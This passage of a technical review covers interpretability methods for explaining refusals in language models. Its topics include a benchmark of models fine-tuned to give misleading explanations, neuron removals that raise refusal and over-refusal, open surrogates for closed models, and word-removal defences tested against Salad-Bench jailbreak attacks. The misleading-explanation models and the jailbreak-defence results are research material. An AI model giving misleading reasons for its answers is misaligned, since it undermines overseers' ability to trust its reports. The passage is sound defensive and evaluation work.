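Here, I is the information the tool's output adds about the answer when the predictor already has everything else. If I is 0.02 nats (a unit of information), accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points, and if I is zero, accuracy cannot rise at all. This limit applies only to a perfect predictor. A real one may fail to use something in the examples, and a tool can then help by highlighting it, without adding any information.

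### Models with a known rule

Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to produce 720 models, each of which answers one of three yes-or-no questions: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a policy. Every input has ten fields, such as a car's brand, price and condition. A randomly generated decision tree determines the correct answer from one to four of these fields. The simplest trees use only one, so the correct answer might be yes for every used car. The researchers kept only models that matched their tree's answers on more than 95% of new inputs.

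They trained the models to explain themselves in one of three ways:

- Faithful: the model gives its answer and then a short reason based on its real rule.
- Absent: the model gives only its answer.
- Misleading: the model gives a reason based on a second tree that uses none of the same fields.

For each model, GPT-5.1 received ten random inputs with the model's answers, plus one tool's output on those inputs, and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied the rule to 90 new inputs. The examples and instructions were the same for every tool.

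To ask a model for its reasons, the researchers started its reply with its own answer and the word "because", then let it continue for ten tokens. The gradient method instead measures how sensitive the log-odds ℓ of "yes" over "no" are to each token's embedding e, the vector that represents the token at the model's input:

$$s_t=\left\|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial e_t}\right\|$$

A field's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. Relevance patching (RelP) produces similar scores by changing how the calculation runs backward through the network. The logit lens converts the activations at each layer into the tokens they would predict if the model stopped there. Circuit tracing maps how features influence each other and the answer.

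The table gives the accuracy on new inputs, averaged over 240 models per column:

| Information added to the ten examples | Absent (%) | Faithful (%) | Misleading (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
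| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking did best when explanations were faithful, although its lead over RelP was within the margin of error of about 2 points. When explanations were misleading, asking did slightly worse than using the examples alone. Across the three conditions, RelP beat the examples alone by 3.7 to 6.4 points, and the plain gradient beat them by 2.6 to 2.9. The last three tools in the table ranged from 2.3 points below the examples alone to 0.5 above.

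RelP helped most when examples were scarce. With three examples instead of ten, it led by about 10 points in the absent and misleading conditions. Its lead shrank as the number of examples rose to 50, but the ranking of the methods stayed much the same.

RelP was also better at finding the right fields than at predicting answers. In the absent condition, its F1 score for naming the fields in the rule was 78.4, compared with 61.6 for the examples alone. Predicting the answers also requires knowing the rule's thresholds, such as the price above which the answer changes. For rules with four fields, every method that used a language model scored between 56% and 61%, not far above guessing.

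A simple program with no internal access did nearly as well as the gradient methods. It generated 200,000 decision trees, discarded those that contradicted the ten examples and combined the votes of the rest. Its accuracy was 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, which beat the plain gradient in two of them and came within 0.2 points of RelP in the third. Some of the gradient methods' advantage may therefore come from compensating for GPT-5.1's imperfect use of the examples. However, the program had an unfair advantage because it was built to look for decision trees, and an auditor would not normally know the form of the rule.

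### Scoring the input with access to the weights

The two tools that clearly helped are internal only in the access they need. A gradient score says which part of the prompt matters, as a leave-one-out score does, but computing it requires the weights. What a method explains and what access it requires are separate questions:

| What the method explains | Outputs are enough | Weights are necessary |
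|---|---|---|
| Parts of the prompt | leave-one-out, Shapley values, counterfactual edits | gradients, integrated gradients, RelP |
| Activations | none directly | probes, sparse autoencoders, activation interventions |

*Pando* is therefore poor evidence that explaining activations beats explaining prompts. It shows that weight access can produce a useful explanation of the prompt.

Someone without the weights could look for the same information by editing the prompt. If an embedding moves by a small amount δ, the log-odds change by approximately

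$$\Delta\ell\approx\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial e_t}\cdot\delta$$

One backward pass gives this estimate for every token. Changing ten fields one at a time would take ten more calls but would directly measure the effect of each whole replacement.

*Pando* did not allow those calls. Every method had to use the same ten random inputs, which Zhong and colleagues list as a limitation. The same number of queries still gave some methods more information than others, since a gradient covers all ten fields of an input and a plain answer is only yes or no. The benchmark shows that gradients beat passive observation, but it did not compare gradients with leave-one-out attribution or with edits that an auditor chooses.

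### Representing a field and using it

Zhong and colleagues argue that most of the internal tools failed because they show what a model represents, not how it decides. An invented example shows the difference. Two tools score the fields "brand" and "colour" in two models with different rules:

| | Model that decides by brand: brand / colour | Model that decides by colour: brand / colour |
|---|---|---|
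| Tool A | 9 / 2 | 9 / 2 |
| Tool B | 9 / 2 | 2 / 9 |

Tool A gives brand the higher score regardless of the rule, while Tool B's scores change with the rule. Tool A's output may accurately reflect how strongly each model represents the car's brand, but it cannot help predict the answers.

For the five two-valued fields in the car models, the identity of the field explained 47% of the variation in the logit lens scores, and whether the field was in the rule explained only another 2%. For RelP, the figures were 3% and 56%. An automated coding agent then tried 78 variations of the method over about 25 hours, but improved on RelP by only 1 or 2 points.

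The explanation is less certain for sparse autoencoders. The researchers scored them by checking which fields were mentioned in the written descriptions of the active features, so this scoring could miss a useful feature if its description was poor. According to the blog post, they also did not adjust the autoencoders to the fine-tuned models, so the autoencoders may have had no feature for a newly learned rule.

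Damage to the test models may also have contributed. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 of the car models that had learned to give only an answer. On a test of general conversation, these models scored 86% as high as the original Gemma. Retraining all 80 on pairs of preferred and rejected answers repaired much of the damage, and the logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the logit lens might do better on less damaged models.

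Wang, Bau and Wallace also found that results for a single model are unreliable. Five runs of RelP on the same three-field model gave accuracies from 47% to 87%, because GPT-5.1 wrote a different rule nearly every time. The averages over hundreds of models are much steadier.

### What should carry over to refusals

*Pando* does not test refusals. Even in the policy scenario, the model only judges whether a described request breaks a rule and never has to decline one. The rules depend on named fields, each in its own place in the prompt, whereas a refusal may depend on the meaning of a whole request, so the size of the gradient advantage should not carry over. The blog post makes a similar point and treats the benchmark's negative results as more trustworthy than its positive ones.

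The gap between what a model represents and what it acts on should carry over, because refusal studies have found it independently. In the study of inserted harm words, activations at the word's position identified it as harmful but barely predicted how much refusal would rise.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found a similar gap in behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short function in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one. They gave an AI predictor many such conversations, each with a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders and two tools that describe activations in words did not improve its predictions for either model tested. In cases where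 the cause did produce the behaviour, the outputs of one of those tools stated this only 0.6% of the time.

Karvonen and colleagues did not test gradients, and they excluded activation interventions because these come close to running the experiment itself. *Pando* did not test interventions either, so neither study weakens the evidence that adding or removing a refusal direction changes refusal.

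The need for a questioning baseline also applies to refusals. A model that refuses often gives a reason, and a researcher should check whether that reason, or a few edits to the prompt, predicts its other refusals as well as an internal tool does. The results from the three conditions show why the stated reason needs testing. Asking the model raised accuracy by 8.8 points over using the examples alone when its explanations were faithful, but lowered it by 1.9 points when they were misleading.

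*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested four internal techniques on 61 models with planted behaviours. Their success depended strongly on the training method, even when the behaviour was equally strong. A tool's success on one set of models with planted behaviours is therefore weak evidence that it will work on refusals learned in ordinary safety training.

### A removal test for neuron rankings

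In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested internal methods called neuron selectors on refusal. These methods rank parts of a model by importance. Each part is one row of a weight matrix and produces one number in a layer's output. Setting the row to zero removes its effect on that output without retraining.

They first tested seven selectors on general language ability in five base models. If a ranking is right, removing the bottom rows should do little harm and removing the top rows should do a lot. They measured harm by perplexity. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens.

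Researchers often trust a ranking if it stays the same when they compute it from different amounts of data. In Llama 3.1 8B, this was a poor guide:

| Selector | Rank correlation between 8 and 128 samples | Perplexity after removing the "least important" 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda (weights and input size) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Average activation size | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
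| Combination of integrated gradients and LRP | 0.945 | 66 |
| LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) | 0.913 | 830 |

The two most stable rankings were by far the worst. Removing the rows with the lowest importance in these rankings left the model doing worse than a uniform guess over Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

For refusal, Eswar and colleagues looked for rows that push a model toward answering harmful requests but not matched harmless ones. They scored each row i by

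$$S_i=\bigl(c_i^{\text{harmful}}-c_i^{\text{harmless}}\bigr)-\lambda g_i$$

Here c is the row's rank, from 0 to 1, for promoting a compliant opening, g is its rank for general language, and λ sets how strongly to protect general ability. Suppose c is 0.9 on harmful prompts and 0.3 on harmless ones, and g is 0.4. With λ at 0.5, the row's score is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Removing the rows with the highest scores should make the model refuse more harmful requests.

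They tested this on four chat models and five kinds of harm. As a control, they removed the same number of random rows from each layer. The results for LRP on Llama 3.1 8B were as follows:

| Type of request | Refused after removing LRP's rows (%) | Refused after removing random rows (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81.4 | 27.4 |
| Crime | 92.6 | 26.4 |
| Adult content | 49.8 | 4.3 |
| Medical | 76.8 | 0.3 |
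| Legal | 56.0 | 0.5 |

The choice of rows mattered, not just the choice of layers. But the medical and legal results required removing 10% of the rows, which destroyed the model's ability to solve grade-school math problems. The edits for hate and crime did less damage, and the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts. Its refusal rate on harder safe prompts from OR-Bench, however, rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The edits therefore increased both correct refusal and over-refusal, but testing only on the matched prompts would have missed the latter.

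Ranking rows by average activation size was meant to increase refusal of hateful requests, but it lowered refusal from 48.8% to 12.4%. That ranking used only the size of the activations, while LRP and integrated gradients measured whether each row promoted compliance, so the result doesn't show that activations are uninformative. The paper's introduction says that the most stable selector reduced refusal, but the most stable selector was Wanda, which the refusal test did not include.

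LRP and integrated gradients both increased refusal, although their top 1% of rows overlapped by only 3% to 6%. A list of "refusal neurons" from either method is therefore only one of the sets that can increase refusal. Joad and colleagues similarly found that many different directions can switch refusal on.

Neither method was best on every model. Integrated gradients won nine of ten comparisons on the two smallest Llama models, but the methods split them evenly on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Good results on one model are therefore not enough reason to choose a method for another. A developer would need to repeat the removal test on the new model, with both random rows and difficult safe prompts as controls.

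## Explaining a closed model by studying an open one

The internal studies of refusal described so far used open models. A defender who relies on a closed model can apply these methods only to a surrogate, an open model studied in its place. The findings may not carry over to the closed model, since the best way to rank neurons differed even among open models. Chlenski and colleagues measured how well explanations carry over when models answer reading questions.

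### Four measures of agreement

The study compared eleven models from four families. Five were open: Llama 3.1 8B and four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The other six were accessed through APIs and treated as closed: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three larger Llama models. Meta publishes the weights of those Llama models, so only three of the six are actually closed.

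The main test was BoolQ, a benchmark of 3,270 passages, each with a true-or-false question. For every prompt, the researchers recorded the log-odds ℓ of "true" over "false". They then removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change Δℓ, the sentence's leave-one-out attribution. From the open models, they also recorded internal signals m for each sentence, such as how much attention it received from the position where the reply begins.

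For a surrogate S and a target T, the measures are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{prediction agreement}&=r^2(\ell_S,\ell_T)\\
\text{attribution agreement}&=r^2(\Delta\ell_S,\Delta\ell_T)\\
\text{internal agreement}&=r^2(m_S,m_T)\\
\text{cross-prediction}&=r^2(m_S,\Delta\ell_T)
\end{aligned}$$

Here r² is the squared correlation, the share of the variation in one set of numbers that a straight-line fit to the other explains. Prediction and attribution agreement require only log-probabilities. Internal agreement requires the weights of both models, so an outsider cannot measure it for a closed one. Cross-prediction requires only the surrogate's weights, so an outsider can use it to test directly whether an internal finding applies to a closed model.

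The table gives the median r² on BoolQ. Two of the internal signals are the size of Δz (the change in the final activation) and its alignment with the readout direction v.

| Comparison | Models compared | Median r² |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | open and closed | 0.669 |
| Attributions | open and closed | 0.404 |
| Mean attention | open and open | 0.904 |
| Size of Δz | open and open | 0.843 |
| Alignment of Δz with v | open and open | 0.201 |
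| Mean attention with the other model's attributions | open and any | 0.002 |
| Alignment with the other model's attributions | open and any | 0.257 |

An r² of 0.404 is a correlation of about 0.64. An open model's attributions therefore help predict a closed model's, but they leave about 60% of the variance unexplained.

Random variation in the closed models' outputs explains almost none of the shortfall. When Chlenski and colleagues ran every model five more times, the results were consistent enough to allow an r² of at least 0.913 for any pair. Some of the agreement has little to do with the passage, because removing the question pushes every model away from its answer and makes their attributions look alike. When only passage sentences were included, the median r² between open and closed models was 0.365.

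### Stable signals that predict little

Mean attention was nearly the same across models but almost useless for predicting attributions. One reason is that attention has no sign. Suppose the most important sentence always receives 60% of the attention, and removing it changes the log-odds by +4 in prompts where it supports "true" and by −4 where it supports "false". Attention is highest on the right sentence in both cases, but it can't be used to predict the direction of the change.

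Ignoring the sign of the attributions helps only a little. Mean attention accounted for 20% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions, and for 14% among passage sentences alone. The researchers also tried two other summaries of attention, the maximum across the network and "rollout", which follows attention from layer to layer. Each summary agreed well between models, with a median r² of about 0.86, but rollout was almost unrelated to the other two. Because all three are stable, we cannot tell from stability which of them, if any, measures a sentence's importance.

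Agreement on the size of Δz has a different weakness, because much of the 0.843 comes from a shared response to the prompt's layout. Removing an instruction from the system prompt, the developer's text that precedes the user's message, moves every model's activations a long way but barely changes the answer. Among passage sentences alone, agreement on size fell to 0.599, but the size of Δz predicted the size of another model's attributions much better, with r² rising from 0.108 to 0.425.

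Chlenski and colleagues call the overall pattern an "access-validity inversion", meaning that the signals that require the most access are stable across models but predict causes poorly. The result for passage sentences suggests that the term describes attention better than it describes internal signals in general.

### Agreement on the answer

The gap between prediction and attribution agreement is harder to interpret than it looks, because much of the prediction score comes from both models knowing the right answer. A small invented example has four prompts with the answer "true" and four with the answer "false":

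| Correct answer | Log-odds in model A | Log-odds in model B |
|---|---|---|
| True | 4, 4, 6, 6 | 4, 6, 4, 6 |
| False | −4, −4, −6, −6 | −4, −6, −4, −6 |

Across all eight prompts, r² is 0.92, but within either row it is zero, so the models show no agreement in which prompts get more confidence. The high overall value comes from a general offset between true and false answers. This offset cancels out in attributions, which are differences between two log-odds for the same question.

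Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the answers separated. These are the medians for open and closed models:

| Prompts | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| Answer is true | 0.429 | 0.388 |
| Answer is false | 0.333 | 0.320 |
| Answer is true, both models correct | 0.188 | 0.533 |
| Answer is false, both models correct | 0.150 | 0.489 |

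The gap nearly disappears within each answer and reverses when both models are correct. Part of the reversal arises because selecting prompts where both models' log-odds have the same sign narrows their range, which tends to lower the correlation. In an earlier abstract on the ICML website, Chlenski and colleagues wrote that prediction agreement "substantially overstates" behavioural agreement. They added the qualification in the November 2026 revision.

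The attribution score matters more than the gap when choosing a surrogate. Prediction agreement is still an easy way to shortlist candidates, because pairs of models that agreed more on predictions also tended to agree more on attributions (rank correlation 0.94).

### Single words and other benchmarks

Chlenski and colleagues tested individual words by sampling 10,000 of about 476,000 possible word deletions in BoolQ. Attribution agreement between open and closed models fell from 0.404 for sentences to 0.130 for words. It fell just as sharply between open models, which give identical results on every run, so variation between runs does not explain the drop. This is discouraging for work on over-refusal, where a single word is often suspected of triggering the refusal and rankings of trigger words already differ between open models.

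The order was the same on the other benchmarks. ANLI tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, WinoGrande has fill-in-the-blank questions with two options, and RACE has reading questions with four options.

| Benchmark | Predictions, open and closed | Attributions, open and closed |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, sentences | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| BoolQ, words | 0.672 | 0.130 |
| ANLI, three difficulty levels | 0.410–0.475 | 0.203–0.239 |
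| WinoGrande | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| RACE | 0.751 | 0.314 |

The figures for ANLI and RACE use an extension of r² to more than two answers, so they cannot be compared in size with the other figures. They also include estimated values, because the APIs returned only the 19 most likely tokens. On ANLI, between 14% and 51% of the necessary scores were missing, depending on the model.

Models agreed even less on the effect of changing the system prompt. Chlenski and colleagues tried ten alternative system prompts on 400 ANLI questions and measured how each shifted the models' log-odds. The average r² between two models' shifts was 0.092, and it was only 0.095 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although their predictions agreed at 0.84. A system prompt that improves a surrogate's behaviour may therefore do little to improve even a closely related model's.

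### Prompts on which a surrogate works

These averages hide large differences between prompts. In a case study, Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen2.5 14B to explain GPT-4o. For each prompt, they calculated how strongly Qwen's answer depended on any one sentence of the passage:

$$\text{support}=\max_i\;\Delta\ell_i\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\ell)$$

Multiplying by the sign of ℓ makes the score positive when a sentence favours the answer Qwen gave. Qwen and GPT-4o had the same most influential sentence 82% of the time in the third of prompts with the highest support, and 47% of the time in the rest. Picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question matched GPT-4o on 63% of the high-support prompts, compared with 29% expected by chance.

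Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify these prompts. A model can be confident without depending on any one sentence, especially when the answer is "false" because the passage never mentions something. Leave-one-out removes one sentence at a time, so it cannot attribute an answer to information the passage lacks. A refusal could be hard to explain for the same reason if it depends on missing context, such as a stated reason for the request.

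The results for wrong answers are the most relevant to refusal failures. Across the six closed models, Qwen's and the target's top sentences matched on 66% to 80% of high-support prompts when both made the same mistake, but on 40% to 49% when only the target was wrong. By analogy, if an open model answers a safe request that a closed model refuses, the open model is a poor source for explaining the refusal.

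### A more favourable result

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, reached a more optimistic conclusion with a different measure. They used LIME, which runs a model on about 1,000 versions of a prompt with parts removed and fits a simple formula to its answers. They then measured fidelity, which is how often the formula predicts the target model's answers. On a sentiment task, a formula fitted to GPT-4o's own answers predicted 91.7% of them, and one fitted to Qwen2.5 7B's answers predicted 89.6% of GPT-4o's. On multiple-choice questions, the figures were 88.0% and 80.8%.

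High fidelity is easier to achieve than matching attributions. If GPT-4o gives the same answer to 85% of the edited prompts, a formula that always predicts that answer has a fidelity of 85% without identifying which parts of the prompt matter.

Liu and colleagues also propose checking a surrogate before using it. On up to 50 prompts where both models give the same answer, they calculate

$$d=q_{\text{surrogate}}-0.9\,q_{\text{target}}$$

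where q is the fidelity of the explanation from each model. They accept the surrogate if d is reliably above zero, and then use it only on prompts where the two models agree. Nearly 99% of the surrogates that passed met the standard when the researchers tested them fully.

The check needs only text, but it would be too lenient for refusals. Suppose a target refuses 90% of the edited versions of a request, and its own explanation has a fidelity of 0.95. A formula that always predicts refusal scores 0.90, so d is 0.90 − 0.855 = +0.045, and the useless formula passes. A defender could avoid this by giving refusals and answers equal weight in the fidelity score.

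### What remains untested for refusals

None of this evidence concerns refusals. Chlenski and colleagues used tasks with a fixed set of answers, and they did not test probes, refusal directions or sparse autoencoder features. Any of these might predict a closed model's behaviour better than attention does.

Comparisons between open models suggest that some internal findings about refusal carry over better than others. Maskey and colleagues analyzed over-refusal in three models and found that, in each, a single direction captured refusals of harmful requests better than it captured over-refusals. The difference was 32.8 percentage points in Llama but 4.3 and 6.2 in the other two, so a defender using Llama as a surrogate for either of the others would have greatly overestimated it.

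The newest closed models also do not return the log-probabilities that the published method requires. Chlenski and colleagues left out the Claude and GPT-5 families for this reason. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* says that requests for log-probabilities are ignored, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists log-probabilities as unsupported. Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). But J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, found them missing from newer versions, and a reply on Google's developer forum confirmed that 3.X models no longer return them. The GPT-5 family was a partial exception. Users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* obtained some log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, with reasoning turned off in the requests they showed.

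### Running the check on refusals

A defender could adapt the method of Chlenski and colleagues to refusals in six steps:

1. Collect safe and harmful requests like those the closed model will receive, including some that it gets wrong.
2. Choose a refusal score and check it against full replies from both models.
3. Remove or replace one part of each request at a time, making the same edits for both models, and record how the score changes.
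4. Calculate r² between the two models' changes, separately for safe and harmful requests.
5. Repeat the measurements to find the highest r² that noise allows, and shuffle one model's changes among similar parts to find the r² that arises without any agreement about content.
6. Test whether the surrogate's internal signal helps predict the closed model's changes on new requests.

With log-probability access, the score can be the one in *Steering to Say No* (2026), which compares a set R of tokens that open refusals with all other tokens:

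$$\text{score}=\log\sum_{t\in R}p_t-\log\sum_{t\notin R}p_t$$

If the API gives "I" a probability of 0.7 and "Sorry" 0.2, the refusal tokens total 0.9 and all other tokens total 0.1, so the score is log 9, or about 2.2. Weng and colleagues instead compared refusal tokens with a list of compliant openings such as "Sure" and "Here". Their method fails if the API's short list contains none of the compliant tokens, which is likely when the model is almost certain to refuse. Comparing refusal tokens with all other tokens only requires the refusal tokens to be on that list.

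Either score can misjudge replies. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) states that extending its internal analysis to closed models would require reliable output-based measures of refusal. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), the phrase "I can't" covered about 88% of refusals by Llama 3.2 3B, but its log-probability separated refusals from other replies with an AUROC of only 0.764. The defender should also score ordinary replies, because *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* found that a multiple-choice format itself changes whether a model refuses.

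With text-only access, the score has to be the share of repeated replies that are refusals, and noise becomes a serious problem. If the true refusal probability is near 0.5, the difference between two shares from 100 replies each has a variance of

$$\frac{2\times0.5\times0.5}{100}=0.005$$

Suppose the true effects of the edits have a standard deviation of 0.10, or a variance of 0.01. With 100 replies per version, sampling noise adds a variance of 0.005, so even a perfect surrogate could reach an r² of only 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.005) = 0.67. With 10 replies per version, the limit would be 0.17. Testing 200 requests with ten parts each, at 100 replies per version, would take 220,000 calls to the closed model.

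Separating safe from harmful requests prevents the problem that inflated prediction agreement on BoolQ. Two models can disagree about all the less obvious requests even when both refuse obvious requests for weapons and answer obvious requests for recipes. The defender should also examine the failures both models share separately from those only the closed model makes, since the BoolQ results suggest that the surrogate will explain the shared failures better.

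For the internal test, the signal could be how far each edit moves the surrogate's activation along its refusal direction. The fair baseline is the surrogate's own leave-one-out scores. If adding the internal signal to those scores does not improve predictions of how the closed model responds to edits, the defender has learned nothing more about that response by reading the surrogate's activations.

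### What a low score rules out

Suppose noise limits r² to 0.67 and the surrogate reaches 0.10. The defender can then rule out using the surrogate to explain which parts of such requests cause the closed model's refusals. The defender can also rule out using the surrogate's internals to explain those effects, because even if a refusal direction accurately explains how the surrogate reacts to a word, the closed model does not react in the same way. But if noise limits r² to 0.17, a score of 0.10 rules out very little.

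A low score does not rule out every surrogate or every kind of explanation. Another open model may do better, and one that fails on single words may still match the closed model on whole sentences. The closed model may also have a refusal direction of its own that responds to different wording.

A high score does not establish that the two models share an internal mechanism. If the readout direction is (1, 0) in both models, and an edit moves one model's activation by (0.3, 4) and the other's by (0.3, −4), the log-odds change by the same amount although the activations move in almost opposite directions. The surrogate could then help the defender choose which words to edit, but its internal features might have no counterpart in the closed model.

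The score also applies only to the behaviour tested. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), a study of five models and 2,304 prompts, models refused unsafe requests in conversation but often carried them out when they could use tools. In the worst case, they carried out 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. A defender whose closed model acts as an agent would have to repeat the check on its tool calls.

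## Defending a model reached only through an API

A company that builds on a closed model cannot retrain it or change its activations, but it can change the prompt, add instructions, filter requests and replies, switch to another model or report the failure to the provider. An explanation of a refusal failure is useful to the company if it helps in choosing among these options.

### Removing the word that matters most

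The most direct way to use an input-level explanation is to find the word responsible for a bad reply and remove it. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) tested this with ConceptX, a method that needs only text access.

ConceptX ignores words such as "the" and scores only content words that have entries in ConceptNet, a public graph of everyday concepts. It runs the model on versions of the prompt with different content words removed, then compares each reply with a target text t, usually the reply to the original prompt. If f(S) is the reply when the prompt keeps the content words S, and E turns a text into a vector, the similarity is

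$$v(S)=\cos\bigl(E(f(S)),\,E(t)\bigr)$$

A word's score is the average similarity over the versions of the prompt that contain it, minus the average over the versions that don't. If these averages are 0.9 and 0.4, the score is 0.5. The versions always include every one that is missing a single word, plus a random sample of the others. When the budget covers only the single-word removals, the scores rank words in the same order as leave-one-out attribution.

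To check the scores against a known answer, Amara and colleagues wrote 240 prompts that stated whether the user was a man or a woman and tended to produce stereotyped replies. ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in more than half the cases on all three models tested. TokenSHAP, an earlier method that scores every token, did so in fewer than 10%.

They then used ConceptX to defend Mistral 7B, a small open model, against 1,113 short prompts from a safety benchmark called Salad-Bench. For each prompt, they removed the highest-scoring word and sent the rest to the model:

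| Defence | Attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3 |
| Remove a random word | 38.3 |
| Paraphrase the prompt | 32.8 |
| Remove the word TokenSHAP ranks highest | 31.2 |
| Remove the word ConceptX ranks highest | 24.2 |
| Remove the word GPT-4o mini blames | 23.3 |
| Add a reminder to answer safely | 22.3 |

ConceptX clearly found words that mattered, because removing them stopped many more attacks than removing random words. Yet a fixed reminder, which requires no explanation, worked at least as well. The difference of 1.9 percentage points is about one standard error if the two results are treated as independent samples, so the defences are roughly tied on safety. But the reminder only adds some text to a single call, while ConceptX needs at least one extra call for every content word.

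With the original reply as the target, the scores measure how much each word helps keep the reply the same, rather than how harmful the word is. The top word is often the topic. When Amara and colleagues changed the target to the word "harmful", the defence got worse, with 31.5% of attacks succeeding. Removing the topic may stop an attack by making the request hard to understand. Amara and colleagues make a similar point when they explain why deleting a word worked better than replacing it with its opposite.

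Removing words from prompts could make harmless questions unanswerable, which would be a serious drawback for ordinary users. The paper's Salad-Bench examples include "Are steroids safe for women to use?" and a question about the penalties for possessing LSD. Neither question can get a useful answer without the word "steroids" or "LSD". Amara and colleagues did not measure how word removal affects harmless requests or test whether the reminder causes over-refusal.

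### Explanations for replies that vary

A closed model may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next, so it makes little sense to attribute a refusal to a single word. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) ask which parts of a prompt would have to be hidden for a type of reply to become rare enough.

The user supplies a classifier for the replies, a way to combine its scores and a threshold. For refusals, this could be a refusal classifier, the share of replies it flags and a limit of 5%. The method then works as follows:

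1. It samples several replies to the original prompt and stops if their score is already below the threshold.
2. It replaces each word or sentence with underscores, one at a time, and samples again.
3. It records every single replacement that brings the score below the threshold.
4. It tries combinations of the remaining parts, smallest first, until it has enough explanations or runs out of time.

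Each explanation is minimal, meaning that hiding only some of its parts would not be enough. When a prompt has several explanations, they are alternatives, so a defender can choose the edit that does the least damage to the request.

Goethals and colleagues tested the method on base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B, which had no chat training. They studied political leaning, toxicity and negative sentiment, but not refusals. For political leaning, they had the models continue news headlines into articles and collected the words that most often explained right-leaning articles. When given 100 new headlines with many of those words, OLMo wrote right-leaning articles 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing the words with synonyms lowered the rate to 31.4%.

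The synonym test didn't include replacing other words as a control. The sentiment study did include a control, and the explanations added little benefit over it. Paraphrasing the sentences that the explanations identified lowered average negative sentiment from 0.39 to 0.28, but paraphrasing randomly chosen sentences lowered it to 0.31, which is almost three quarters of the same reduction. The comparison is somewhat biased against the explanations, because 31.6% of the random sentences were also in an explanation.

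Small samples can also produce false explanations. Goethals and colleagues used 10 replies per version for political leaning and sentiment, and 100 for toxicity, which was much rarer. Suppose a model refuses a 20-word prompt 60% of the time and no single word matters. With 10 replies per version and a threshold of one half, each masked version has a 17% chance of falling below the threshold by chance. About three words would then appear to explain the refusals. Repeating the test on fresh replies would remove most of them.

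Prompt-level attribution finds nothing when a model behaves the same way whatever the prompt contains. If no edit to a safe request reduces refusals, the cause may be the system prompt, a filter or the model's general caution, and a defender is unlikely to fix the problem by rewording users' requests.

### Edits that no user would write

Replacing a word with underscores keeps its place in the sentence, but the model can sometimes infer the missing word. In "How do I ____ a Python process?", "kill" is easy to infer. If the refusals continue, the word may be unimportant, or the model may have filled it in. A blank could also make an ordinary request look as though the user is hiding something, which might raise the refusal rate.

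Some versions of ConceptX avoid gaps while scoring words by substituting neutral replacements or antonyms. GPT-4o mini supplies the neutral replacements, such as "individual" for "leader". These made the edited prompts more natural but the jailbreak defence slightly worse, with 28.1% of attacks succeeding instead of 24.2%. Natural edits are not necessarily better for choosing which word to delete, since the final prompt will have a gap anyway.

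For over-refusal, the defender usually wants a replacement that preserves the request, so the test should use one too. Blaming a word is much safer if deleting it, masking it and replacing it with a synonym all lower refusals than if only one of these does. The test should also cover function words, which ConceptX leaves out. Amara and colleagues found that "not" and "without" strongly affected sentiment judgments in Gemma 3 4B, and they could matter just as much in a request about how not to poison a dog.

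### The number of calls

Suppose a defender wants leave-one-out scores for a 20-word prompt and can see only text. There are 21 versions, the original and one for each missing word. Ten replies to each take 210 calls. If the refusal rate is near 0.5, the standard error of the difference between two versions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.5\times0.5}{10}}\approx0.22$$

A word that changes the refusal rate by 20 percentage points could not be distinguished from noise. Lowering the standard error to 0.05 takes 200 replies per version, or 4,200 calls in total.

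Because every score uses the original prompt, collecting more replies to it than to each edited version achieves the same precision with fewer calls. For 20 words, the best ratio is about √20, or 4.5 to 1. With 548 replies to the original and 123 to each edited version, the standard error is still 0.05 but the total falls to 3,008 calls.

| Method for a 20-word prompt | Prompt versions | Calls | Standard error of a score |
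|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, 10 replies each | 21 | 210 | 0.22 |
| Leave-one-out, 200 replies each | 21 | 4,200 | 0.05 |
| Leave-one-out, extra replies to the original | 21 | 3,008 | 0.05 |
| Exact Shapley values, one reply each | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | about 0.05 |

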